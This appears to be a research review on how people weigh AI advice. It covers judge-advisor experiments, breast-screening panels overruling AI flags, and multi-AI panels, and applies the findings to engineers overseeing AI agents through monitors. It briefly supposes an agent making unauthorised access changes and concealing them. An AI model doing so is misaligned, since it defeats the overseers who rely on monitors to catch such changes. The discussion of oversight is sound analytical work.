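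Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela argue in their September 2025 meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing fast and often comes from how researchers study it. If so, results from 2015 are a poor guide to how much weight an engineer who works with capable AI agents every day gives an AI's estimate.

### Three advisers and 69 participants

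In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people on a university course to play a city manager. In each round, participants forecast a number, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, then saw a recommendation and gave a final forecast. The recommendation appeared to come from the city's own AI system (the equivalent of a company AI), a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

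| Adviser | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.44 |

The fitted weight is the single weight that best reproduces everyone's final forecasts. By this measure, participants relied most on the company AI. When Liu and Sinchaisri instead averaged each person's weight of advice, the order reversed, and participants relied most on the human expert. The measures differ because the fitted weight depends mostly on rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast, with a gap of 100 units counting a hundred times as much as a gap of 10.

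With so few participants, both rankings are weak evidence. The observed difference between the company AI and the human expert is only 0.10, and the intervals in the table imply a margin of error of roughly 0.25 in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 0.10 would take about 430 participants. Even then, the label might not be the cause of the difference, because everyone met the advisers in the same order and on different tasks. Liu and Sinchaisri do not claim that the label had an effect.

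The study shows that participants used the AI advice, since even the lowest interval starts at 0.36. When both AI systems gave advice at once, participants put a weight of 0.37 on the company AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast.

People can also give an AI's estimate no weight because they never look at it. In ten later rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 25% of rounds with ten-character codes. Some tried to type the code but ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw the advice in these rounds, and three saw it in all ten. The codes got longer as the game went on, so boredom may explain part of the decline. An overseer who has to open another page to see a monitor's estimate may similarly never see it, for reasons unrelated to distrust.

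### Human and AI advisers on the same case

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) reports studies that fixed the accuracy of every source. In the first, 60 people played an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. They saw the patient's symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, each from a human or an AI clinician. The researchers told them that the symptom and each clinician indicated the correct diagnosis two-thirds of the time, and that each clinician had separate information. Participants earned bonuses for correct diagnoses and well-calibrated confidence.

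Under these rules, Bayes' rule gives every piece of evidence the same weight, set here to 1 on a log-odds scale. Participants gave human advice a weight of 1.00 and AI advice a weight of 0.87. The difference was statistically clear but small. A diagnosis that is right two-thirds of the time should move someone from 50% to 67%, and a weight of 0.87 moves them to 65% instead.

The label mattered more when the evidence was evenly balanced. Participants followed the symptom 69% of the time when one human agreed with it and two AIs favored the other disease, but only 57% of the time when one AI agreed with it and two humans favored the other disease. When one human and one AI disagreed, participants followed the symptom 87% of the time if the human agreed with it and 81% if the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance.

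The same discount has a larger effect on strong evidence about rare events. Suppose the base rate is 2% and a monitor reports a 60% risk. An engineer who gives the monitor's evidence a weight of 0.87 will treat the risk as about 46%. With the same weight, a report of 5% becomes 4.4%. Neither change affects the decision at the engineer's 10% threshold, but the drop from 60% to 46% would at a threshold of 50%. This is only an illustration, because no single diagnosis in the experiment was nearly as informative as a 60% report from the monitor would be.

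Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the social influence of human advisers, but they acknowledge that participants may have thought the humans were more accurate despite the instructions. Participants may also have thought of several AI clinicians as one system. It would then be reasonable to give the second AI less weight, since two copies of a system are likely to make the same errors.

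In a second study, with 50 people, the advisers' accuracy varied and a bar chart showed it next to each diagnosis. This time participants gave human and AI advice the same weight, 0.30, but that was far less than the advice deserved. Even when the evidence made one disease 99% likely, they chose it only 68% of the time. Each case set three advisers of one kind against one of the other, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that combining so many figures was too demanding. Showing the advisers' accuracy may have removed a small bias between sources, but it may also have contributed to a much larger neglect of all of them.

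### How people respond to an AI's verdict

Many monitors raise an alert without giving a probability. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, with 377 US residents in July 2026. Participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 face photographs was over 21. An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of estimates.

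Participants left their estimate unchanged 79% of the time. Their estimates hardly changed when the AI's answer matched a confident first estimate, and changed most when it contradicted one. When the AI's answer was "over 21", participants who had put the chance of that at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32%, while those who had started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about 8 points.

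Bayes' rule implies a different pattern. The AI classified as "over 21" about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. If its errors were unrelated to the participant's, an "over 21" result should raise an estimate of 2.5% to about 7%, and an estimate of 45% to about 69%. By this standard, participants changed their estimates far too much when they had been nearly certain and far too little when they had been unsure. The large changes may still have been sensible, because many of the confident first estimates were wrong.

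An engineer who is almost sure a change is harmless might therefore react strongly to an alert, while an undecided one might barely respond. But the AI's answer in this experiment was "over 21" about half the time. An engineer who sees many alerts may take each one less seriously.

Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it. The AI was right 76% of the time, so participants would have done better to follow it on every photograph. The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, but they revised their estimates in much the same way as the other half.

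This is underreliance, but it does not show that people discounted the advice because it came from an AI, since nobody in the experiment received human advice. To compare the two, Kovach and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which lay people gave a probability, saw numerical advice labelled as human or AI, and then revised their answer. The advice was the same under both labels, and people moved about equally far towards it. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

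### Distrust of the AI or confidence in oneself

People may give an AI's estimate too little weight because they underrate the AI or because they overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated these causes in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information than because they underestimated the AI. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researchers call underestimating the AI "AI neglect" and say that overconfidence explains most of the departure from Bayes' rule.

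Other experiments fit this explanation. Zhong and colleagues' first group gave the symptom, their own piece of evidence, a weight of 1.41. This was 0.40 more than they gave human advice, while human advice got only 0.14 more than AI advice. Kovach and colleagues also found that participants who were more confident in their first estimates gave the AI less weight, and that those who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more. These correlations come from a survey at the end of the experiment, so people may have rated the AI more highly because they had relied on it heavily.

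If engineers' overconfidence in their own estimates is the main problem, persuading them to trust monitors will solve only part of it. Feedback on their past estimates might help more than another chart of the monitor's accuracy. Relying too much on the AI is also a danger, since the fact-checkers put in less effort when its predictions were confident.

### When an AI label protects a mistake

An AI label can also make people less likely to correct an error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, along with everything they needed to spot the error. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark appeared to come from a person or an AI, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. They then measured how far the mark still was from the correct one after the teachers revised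 it. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, and describes an exercise that was marked five but was worth eight by its own arithmetic.

Teachers corrected lenient marks about equally often whether the marks were labelled as an AI's or a person's, but they were less likely to correct an overly harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the AI label widened the remaining gap by 22%. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

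The participants were professionals checking work in their own field, so the study is closer to oversight than most label experiments. If a harsh mark is comparable to a high risk estimate, overseers may be less likely to reject a false alarm from an AI monitor than one from a colleague, and the label would not affect how often they corrected an estimate that was too low. The comparison is loose, though, because a harsh mark hurts a student while a false alarm mostly wastes time, and because overseers can rarely check an estimate with simple arithmetic.

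The title of Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, suggests that what the teachers said about AI did not match what they did. A company that wants to know how its reviewers treat a monitor should therefore look at their decisions rather than survey their attitudes.

### What changes the weight

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of 120 articles, reports that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. This could be a particular problem for AI monitors because they assess so many cases. Suppose a monitor misjudges 30 of 1,000 access changes and a human reviewer misjudges 4 of 50. The monitor is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer 8%, but the engineer has seen the monitor fail 30 times and the reviewer only four. Comparing error rates instead of remembered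 mistakes would correct this.

A harsher reaction to an AI's mistake can still be reasonable. If a monitor misreads a change to one kind of permission, it will probably misread the next such change too, whereas a person may have been tired or may learn from the error. The engineer should then give the monitor's estimates less weight on similar changes but not on unrelated ones.

People also judge whether the task suits the adviser. Baines and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose a human adviser to identify the emotion in a photograph and an AI to do arithmetic. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that investment experts believed AI could use explicit knowledge effectively, but were less sure that it could use tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. An engineer might similarly accept a monitor's finding that an account gained write access, but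 doubt its judgment that the agent's explanation sounded evasive. Current AI systems may be good at both tasks, so overseers need to check such doubts against the system's track record.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no clear preference when they only evaluated it. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. An engineer might therefore rate a monitor's report highly in a weekly review and still want a colleague's opinion before pausing an agent.

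Responsibility for the outcome may be part of the reason. An engineer who follows a colleague's advice can share the blame if it turns out badly, while having relied on a monitor's 5% estimate may sound like a weak excuse. However, the meta-analysis compared deciding with evaluating and did not isolate blame. Engineers may have less reason to discount a well-tested monitor if their company's rules make clear that following it is reasonable.

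Evidence on expertise is mixed. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in a field, and *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. But the Greek teachers who were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Familiarity with AI and expertise in the task may have opposite effects on how much weight people give AI estimates, and many people who oversee AI agents have both. Experts also make better first estimates than novices, so they should give most advice less weight, whether it comes from an AI or a person.

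### Which discounts are justified

The engineer can work out how much of a discount is justified before attributing it to the estimate's AI source. If events the monitor rated at 60% have happened about 40% of the time, but the engineer treats a 60% estimate as 25%, the monitor's accuracy does not explain the remaining 15 points. The engineer could be giving the estimate less weight because an AI made it, or could be attached to their own first estimate.

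An estimate's source can also matter in ways that overall accuracy doesn't capture. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may share the agent's blind spots, so its low risk estimate deserves less weight than the same estimate from an unrelated monitor with an equally good overall record. An engineer who discounts the estimate for this reason is responding to a likely shared error rather than to the fact that an AI made it. A human reviewer's estimate deserves a similar discount if the reviewer read the monitor's report first, because the two estimates are no longer based on separate evidence.

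A company could test its own reviewers without misleading them. It would collect closed cases in which the monitor and a human reviewer had independently given the same figure, so the figure could truthfully be attributed to either. Other reviewers would estimate the risk from the log, see the figure attributed at random to the monitor or the human, and then revise their estimates. If they revised less when the figure was attributed to the monitor, the company could check whether the monitor's record on such cases was worse than the human reviewers'. Cases where the two agree exactly may be easier than most, so the result might not hold for harder ones.

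Developers who expect overseers to discount a monitor may be tempted to exaggerate its figures. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, if an engineer starts at 20% and gives the monitor a weight of 0.55, the monitor would have to report about 93% to bring the engineer to 60%. An engineer who trusted the monitor completely would believe the risk was 93%.

Liu and Sinchaisri also tested a form of exaggeration. In some rounds, they set the company AI's advice as far above the right answer as the personal AI's was below it, or the reverse, so that the two errors cancelled out. Participants' average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Some error remained because participants still gave some weight to their own forecasts. The researchers could adjust the advice this precisely only because they knew the right answer, which a monitor's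 developers do not know.

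## How do professionals settle disagreements between AI and colleagues at work?

Breast-screening panels usually reject a warning that only the AI has raised. Most of these warnings are false alarms, but the panels dismiss some cancers too. They also seem to want stronger evidence from an AI than from a colleague. Screening is unusually good for studying such disagreements because clinics record the human and AI readings separately, someone has to settle each dispute, and cancers that appear later help show which reading was right.

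### Double reading and arbitration

In double reading, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Arbitration settles the final decision. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main versions of arbitration in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Some centres arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others arbitrate whenever at least one reader wants to recall the woman.

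Doctors confirm some cancers soon after recalling a woman for more tests. Others are interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a normal screening result, or next-round cancers, which readers find at the next routine screening (three years later in the UK). If an AI flagged the earlier mammogram of a woman with one of these later cancers, it may have detected a sign of cancer that the readers missed. It may also have been right by chance, since some of these cancers were not yet visible.

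### Panels recall fewer women on the AI's word

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram, and a panel discussed each mammogram that at least one of them flagged. Dembrower and colleagues analysed the panels' decisions for 54,991 women in a 2025 paper in *Radiology*. The table combines percentages from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* with counts from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

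| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

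The panels recalled 86 women whom only the AI had flagged, and 19 of them had cancer. They recalled 263 whom only one radiologist had flagged, and nine had cancer. Recalling women flagged only by the AI found about twice as many cancers with about a third as many recalls.

The panels also seem to have made little use of the AI's normal readings. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panels recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. When the AI and only one radiologist flagged it, the panels recalled fewer women, but one in four of those recalled had cancer. Both cases were two-to-one votes, so a simple majority rule can't explain the difference.

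Some of the extra cancers could have been in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have done harm. But Diagnostic Imaging reports a similar gap for invasive cancers alone. Among recalled women, 13% of those flagged only by the AI had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those flagged by a single radiologist.

### Does a higher yield prove a double standard?

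Cancer was found in 22% of recalled women flagged by AI, against 3.4% of those flagged by a colleague. These yields could differ even if panels recalled everyone above the same level of risk, because a yield is an average over everyone recalled, while the panel's standard only decides borderline cases. The gap therefore does not show that panels turned away AI-flagged women whom they would have recalled on a colleague's word.

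The panels could have produced the Swedish figures while applying a single standard, such as recalling every woman whose risk of cancer was above 3%. If every woman recalled on a radiologist's flag had a 3.4% risk, the yield would be 3.4%. If half the women recalled on an AI flag had a 4% risk and the other half had a 40% risk, the yield would be 22%. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often cancer occurred among the borderline cases, or at least among the women the panels did not recall. Dembrower and colleagues planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed.

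They also acknowledged, according to AuntMinnie, that the AI may react to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that sees nothing in the marked area may sincerely put the risk below 3%. It would then be applying the same recall standard to everyone, but giving the AI's track record too little weight when estimating the risk.

Another possibility is that panel members favour their own earlier readings, as people do in judge-advisor experiments whoever the adviser is. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues studied a German screening programme where this could easily happen (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026). For each of 15,356 women, two radiologists read the mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged it, it went to a meeting of two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's result. When only the AI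 had flagged it, both original readers had already judged it unsuspicious.

The outcomes of disagreements between the AI and the radiologists can be calculated from the paper's totals. The panel recalled 149 (17%) of the 861 women flagged only by the AI, and ten of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 414 (40%) of the 1,041 women flagged only by the radiologists, and 13 of those recalled had cancer. Both kinds of flag led to about 12 cancers per 1,000 women flagged, although the panel recalled the radiologists' cases more than twice as often. The share of recalled women who had cancer was again higher for the AI's cases (6.7% against 3.1%), but with so few cancers this gap could be due to chance.

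A panel could reasonably require a higher probability of cancer before acting on the AI's flag alone if it knew that the cancers only the AI finds tend to be less dangerous, because missing a slow-growing cancer does less harm on average. In Germany, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that tends to grow slowly, while four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. But nothing in the study shows that the panel reasoned this way, and ten cancers are too few to support such a policy.

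The gap was even wider in a larger programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that alerts a radiologist who has judged a mammogram normal when the AI finds it highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the 2,233 alerts they saw. This led to 541 recalls, of which 204 (38%) found cancer. Radiologists also sent 8,032 mammograms to a panel although the AI had classified them as normal. This led to 1,905 recalls, of which 20 (1%) found cancer.

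These radiologists changed their minds after almost half of the AI's alerts. But the yields suggest that the programme could have avoided many recalls by giving more weight to the AI's normal readings, while missing some of those 20 cancers. The 1,156 rejected alerts are harder to judge because their value depends on how many of those women later turned out to have cancer.

### What arbitration removes

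Warren and colleagues used mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, most of them taken in 2016, and counted the cancers that emerged over 39 months. This let them follow women whom panels had decided not to recall. They paired the first reader's original decision with the original second reader's and, separately, with that of an AI system from Google, which employs several of the paper's authors. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that required it. The readers saw boxes around the areas that the AI had marked as suspicious, but no scores.

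The final results were almost the same with the AI as with a human second reader. The process with the AI caught 49.2% of all cancers, including those that emerged later, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. It correctly cleared 96.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. Using the AI halved the number of initial readings for the women whose images it could process, but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, reading time still falls by 40%.

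Arbitration removed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls. It also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had detected 13 of these cancers, another 28 were diagnosed before the next screening round, and 52 were detected in that round.

The panels therefore overruled 2,400 AI recalls, about one in 26 of which involved a cancer. Whether they should have recalled more of these women depends on the action threshold. According to AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate*, researchers estimate that the NHS programme needs 80 to 84 additional recalls to avoid one interval cancer. Recalling all 2,400 women could have avoided at most 28 interval cancers, or one for every 86 recalls, which is close to the programme's usual rate before counting any benefit from finding the other 65 cancers. The panels' decisions thus look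 defensible as a group, although a panel that could identify the highest-risk women among the 2,400 would do better to recall them.

The AI's boxes did not always show where the cancer was. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of the 84, the AI had correctly flagged the woman but boxed the wrong area. In 24 it boxed only the cancer, and in 20 it boxed the cancer and something else. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI located only one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly reports that the AI flagged 25% of future interval cancers but located the precise lesion in only 58% of those.

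A panel may correctly find healthy tissue in the box an AI marked and still be wrong to send the woman home. Similarly, if a monitor flags an agent's work as suspicious but quotes a harmless step as the reason, an engineer could be wrong to dismiss the alert. Past cases would show whether the monitor's alerts remain informative when its explanations are wrong. If so, the engineer should check the rest of the work after ruling out the quoted step.

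The panels sometimes also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. About three-quarters of the 93 women had them on file, compared with about half of all the women in the AI cases that went to arbitration. The panels said that these images changed their decision in roughly two-thirds of the cases that had them, perhaps because a suspicious area looked the same as it had years before. The images led the panels to the wrong answer in these cases, although extra information is a good reason to overrule an AI.

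In the same study, the arbitration panels did hardly better at recognising later cancers than if they had picked flagged women at random. With two human readers, at least one reader flagged 51 of the women who went on to have an interval or next-round cancer, and 21 of them (41%) were still due for recall after arbitration. With the AI, 124 such women were flagged and 31 (25%) were still due for recall. The shares were almost identical among flagged women who stayed free of cancer, at about 40% with two human readers and 27% with the AI.

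The AI had more than doubled the number of later cancers that were flagged, but arbitration removed most of that gain. By contrast, panels kept more than 90% of the cancers that the original screening had found. This comparison favors the human readers, though, because a cancer counted as found at screening only if the original process had led to a recall.

The outcome also depends on how a clinic sets up the process. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports that recall rates with AI ranged from 21% lower to 13% higher than without it. The review attributes this range to the threshold for an AI flag and how clinics arbitrate disagreements, not to the algorithm.

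Randomised trials can show whether a whole process works, even when nobody knows who was right in each dispute. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women. The group with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the group with ordinary double reading, so the AI did not lead to more missed cancers.

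A much larger British trial called EDITH has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its entry in the ISRCTN public register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three arms: AI in place of the second reader, AI that sorts women by risk, and ordinary double reading. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, states that people will still make the final decisions through standard arbitration. EDITH should therefore show which process works best with human arbitration, but not whether clinics would do better if arbitrators could not overrule some AI flags.

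### When the second reader knows who read first

None of these studies hid the source of a flag from the panels, so we cannot tell distrust of AI from doubts about the flag itself. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) hid the source in half of its cases. Four radiologists in Strasbourg each acted as second reader for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the marks of a first reader, chosen at random to be either an AI or one of five other radiologists. They could accept, dismiss or add marks, and had the final say.

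The AI was about as good as the human first readers at finding cancers but raised more false alarms. It correctly cleared 71.5% of the breasts without cancer, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The second readers corrected only some of these false alarms, so final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one.

When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the result reversed, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a colleague's. Second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than their colleagues'. They may have checked the AI more carefully, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. For example, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

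Telling second readers who had read first also helped. They corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew, compared with 13.6% when they did not. All of them had received information about the AI's accuracy and common failures, so they had some idea of what to look for once they knew a mark came from the AI.

The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI and none by a radiologist. They knew the source in seven of these cases and not in the other six. The main reason was more likely that the marks were unconvincing than that the readers distrusted AI. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, and distrust should have led the readers to dismiss far more of the marks when they knew the source. This supports the idea that the Swedish panels rejected many AI flags because they could not see what the AI had detected.

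Four second readers and 13 dismissals are not much evidence, however, and readers may behave differently when so many women have cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% of the mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, while those who read them as part of a study flagged 59%. The Strasbourg readers also had no earlier mammograms to consult, and the AI's maker took part in the research.

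### When nobody learns who was right

Records from many other professions are much harder to interpret, because the decision changes the outcome. Suppose the police in Durham had detained a suspect whom their tool rated as high risk, against an officer's own judgment, and no crime followed. The record would not show whether the tool was wrong or the detention prevented a crime. The same problem arises when a judge refuses bail or a child-welfare worker removes a child from a home. Recalling a woman after a mammogram is different because it does not change whether she already had cancer, and further tests can show whether she did.

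An engineer who pauses an AI agent is in a position closer to the screening panel's. The pause does not alter the access change that led to the alert, and someone can ask the folder's owner whether they approved the change. A company could therefore build most of the Swedish table from its own records, by counting how often engineers act on warnings that only the monitor raised and on warnings that only a reviewer raised, and how often each kind turns out to be justified.

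It would have much more trouble checking the alerts that engineers dismiss. A missed breast cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it, so the London study could count the correct AI warnings that had been overruled. But an unauthorised change may never be discovered, and an agent might even conceal it. If those missed changes aren't counted, a high yield from the monitor's warnings would be as ambiguous as it was in Sweden.

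The company can recover some of the missing outcomes by investigating a random sample of dismissed alerts. Among the 2,400 overruled AI recalls in London, a random 100 would have included about four women with cancer. Real incidents may be far rarer among dismissed alerts about AI agents. If one in 200 is a real incident, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none, and the company would need to sample about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An investigator who only rereads the same log may repeat the original reviewer's mistake, so the audit should use other evidence, such as approval records or the folder owner's account.

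Even with such an audit, the size of the effects in screening would be a poor guide to what engineers do. Radiologists train for years on images with confirmed diagnoses, and NHS screening finds about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so its readers see real cases regularly. An engineer may go months without a confirmed incident and has little chance to learn which of the monitor's warnings to trust. Engineers probably do share the screening readers' difficulty in acting on a warning when they can't see the reason for it. That difficulty could be greater with AI agents, whose logs can be too long for anyone to read in full.

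## What do people do when several AI assessors disagree?

People are more likely to accept an AI verdict when they can see that several AI assessors agree on it, even if the verdict is wrong. Disagreement makes people doubt the AI in some experiments and has no effect in others, and it seldom helps them work out which assessor is right.

### A second opinion on every case

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave a verdict on each review and got 15 right. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, a control group saw only the AI's verdict. Three other groups also saw another worker's verdict on each review, which matched the AI's 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

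In all three groups, the second opinions made participants less likely to accept the AI's wrong verdicts (overreliance) but more likely to reject its correct ones (underreliance). When the second opinions mostly matched the AI, overreliance was about 12 percentage points lower than in the control group, and underreliance was about 6 points higher. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two changes roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. If both changes stayed the same size, second opinions would raise accuracy for an AI that was right less than about 66% of the time and lower it for a more accurate one.

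Participants reacted to disagreement even when it was a poor sign that the AI was wrong. The workers who mostly agreed with the AI contradicted 40% of its wrong verdicts and 18% of its correct ones, so their disagreement was a useful warning. The workers who seldom agreed with the AI contradicted it almost as often when it was right (69%) as when it was wrong (73%). Their opinions reduced overreliance the most, even though they were right on about 42% of the reviews, which is worse than chance.

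Lu and colleagues also modelled individual decisions. With no second opinion, a typical participant accepted a correct AI verdict 87% of the time and a wrong one 79% of the time. When a worker who usually agreed with the AI contradicted it, these figures fell to 67% and 55%. Second opinions that agreed with the AI did not make participants trust it more.

The participants may have used disagreement as a shortcut. Half of them finished the experiment within 176 seconds, even though the 20 reviews came to nearly 6,000 words. They were more like reviewers rushing through a queue of alerts than engineers reading a single log carefully.

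In a second experiment, 516 participants saw the same workers' opinions, but some were told that the opinions came from another AI model. This made no significant difference.

### A second opinion on request

In the third experiment, 336 people took part, and those outside the control group could press a button to see a second opinion. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose and overreliance did not fall significantly. But only a little over a third of them pressed it, so Lu and colleagues separately analyzed the people who did.

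The most promising result comes from 31 people who requested opinions from the mostly agreeing workers. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with someone of similar background from the control group. The 31 accepted 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their matches, and their underreliance was not significantly higher. They were accurate 73% of the time and their matches 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people who requested opinions from the workers who seldom agreed with the AI, underreliance rose again.

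This is weak evidence that asking for a second opinion works better than always seeing one. People who ask may already doubt the AI, and matching them by age or education does not account for that. They were also poor at judging when to ask. Those with access to the mostly agreeing workers requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

### A dissenting model that gives reasons

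Lu and colleagues suggest that people might think harder about a second opinion if it came with reasons. Reingold, Shen and Talati had tried something similar in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), where 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. An AI gave a verdict on each review and was wrong on eight. One group saw the AI's verdict with the words supporting it highlighted. Another group also saw that a second model disagreed, and the words supporting the opposite verdict.

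The group that saw the dissenting model accepted significantly fewer of the first AI's wrong verdicts, and its accuracy did not fall significantly. Another group saw evidence for and against the verdict from the first model alone, and relied on wrong verdicts more than the group that saw the dissenting model. Both groups saw evidence on both sides, so the benefit probably came from a second model disagreeing.

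However, the second model disagreed with the first on every review, because Reingold and colleagues selected only reviews on which the two differed. Participants may have learned to trust the first AI less, and this group did report the lowest trust. Trusting an AI less also reduces accuracy only slightly when the AI is right just 60% of the time. No group saw the disagreement without the reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether the reasons helped.

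### Panels of three and five AIs

An engineer with several monitors can see how many of them agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied this situation in *More Isn't Always Better*, with 348 online workers in Japan. In the main study, 260 of them predicted one of three things from short profiles: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each of 50 profiles, participants gave a first answer, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

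Every AI was right on exactly 70% of the profiles, and participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. Three AIs led to better final answers than one in the income task (73.7% correct versus 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% versus 64%), but not in the reoffending task. Five AIs did not lead to significantly better final answers than one in any task.

The table gives the share of cases in which participants switched to the AI's answer, or to the majority answer of an AI panel, after first disagreeing with it.

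| AIs and how they voted | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one of five AIs disagreed with the other four, people switched much less often in the reoffending and dating tasks. In the income task, switching fell from 88% to 74%, which could be due to chance. The drop to 30% when the AIs split three to two could not be due to chance.

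Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them usually helped, but participants also followed them when they were wrong. In the income task, participants who disagreed with a unanimous panel of five switched to its answer 99% of the time when the panel was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. With one dissenter, they switched to the majority's answer 80% of the time when it was right and 49% of the time when it was wrong, so they were better at telling right majorities from wrong ones. When the panel split three to two, the figures were 31% and 32%, so participants could not tell right majorities from wrong ones.

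Participants' final answers were significantly more accurate than their first answers in all three tasks when the five AIs voted four to one, but in none when the vote was three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of significant improvement to confusion and hesitation over the nearly even splits, and suggest this is why five AIs did not help more. Participants' confidence rose after a unanimous vote in every task and fell after a three-to-two vote in two of them.

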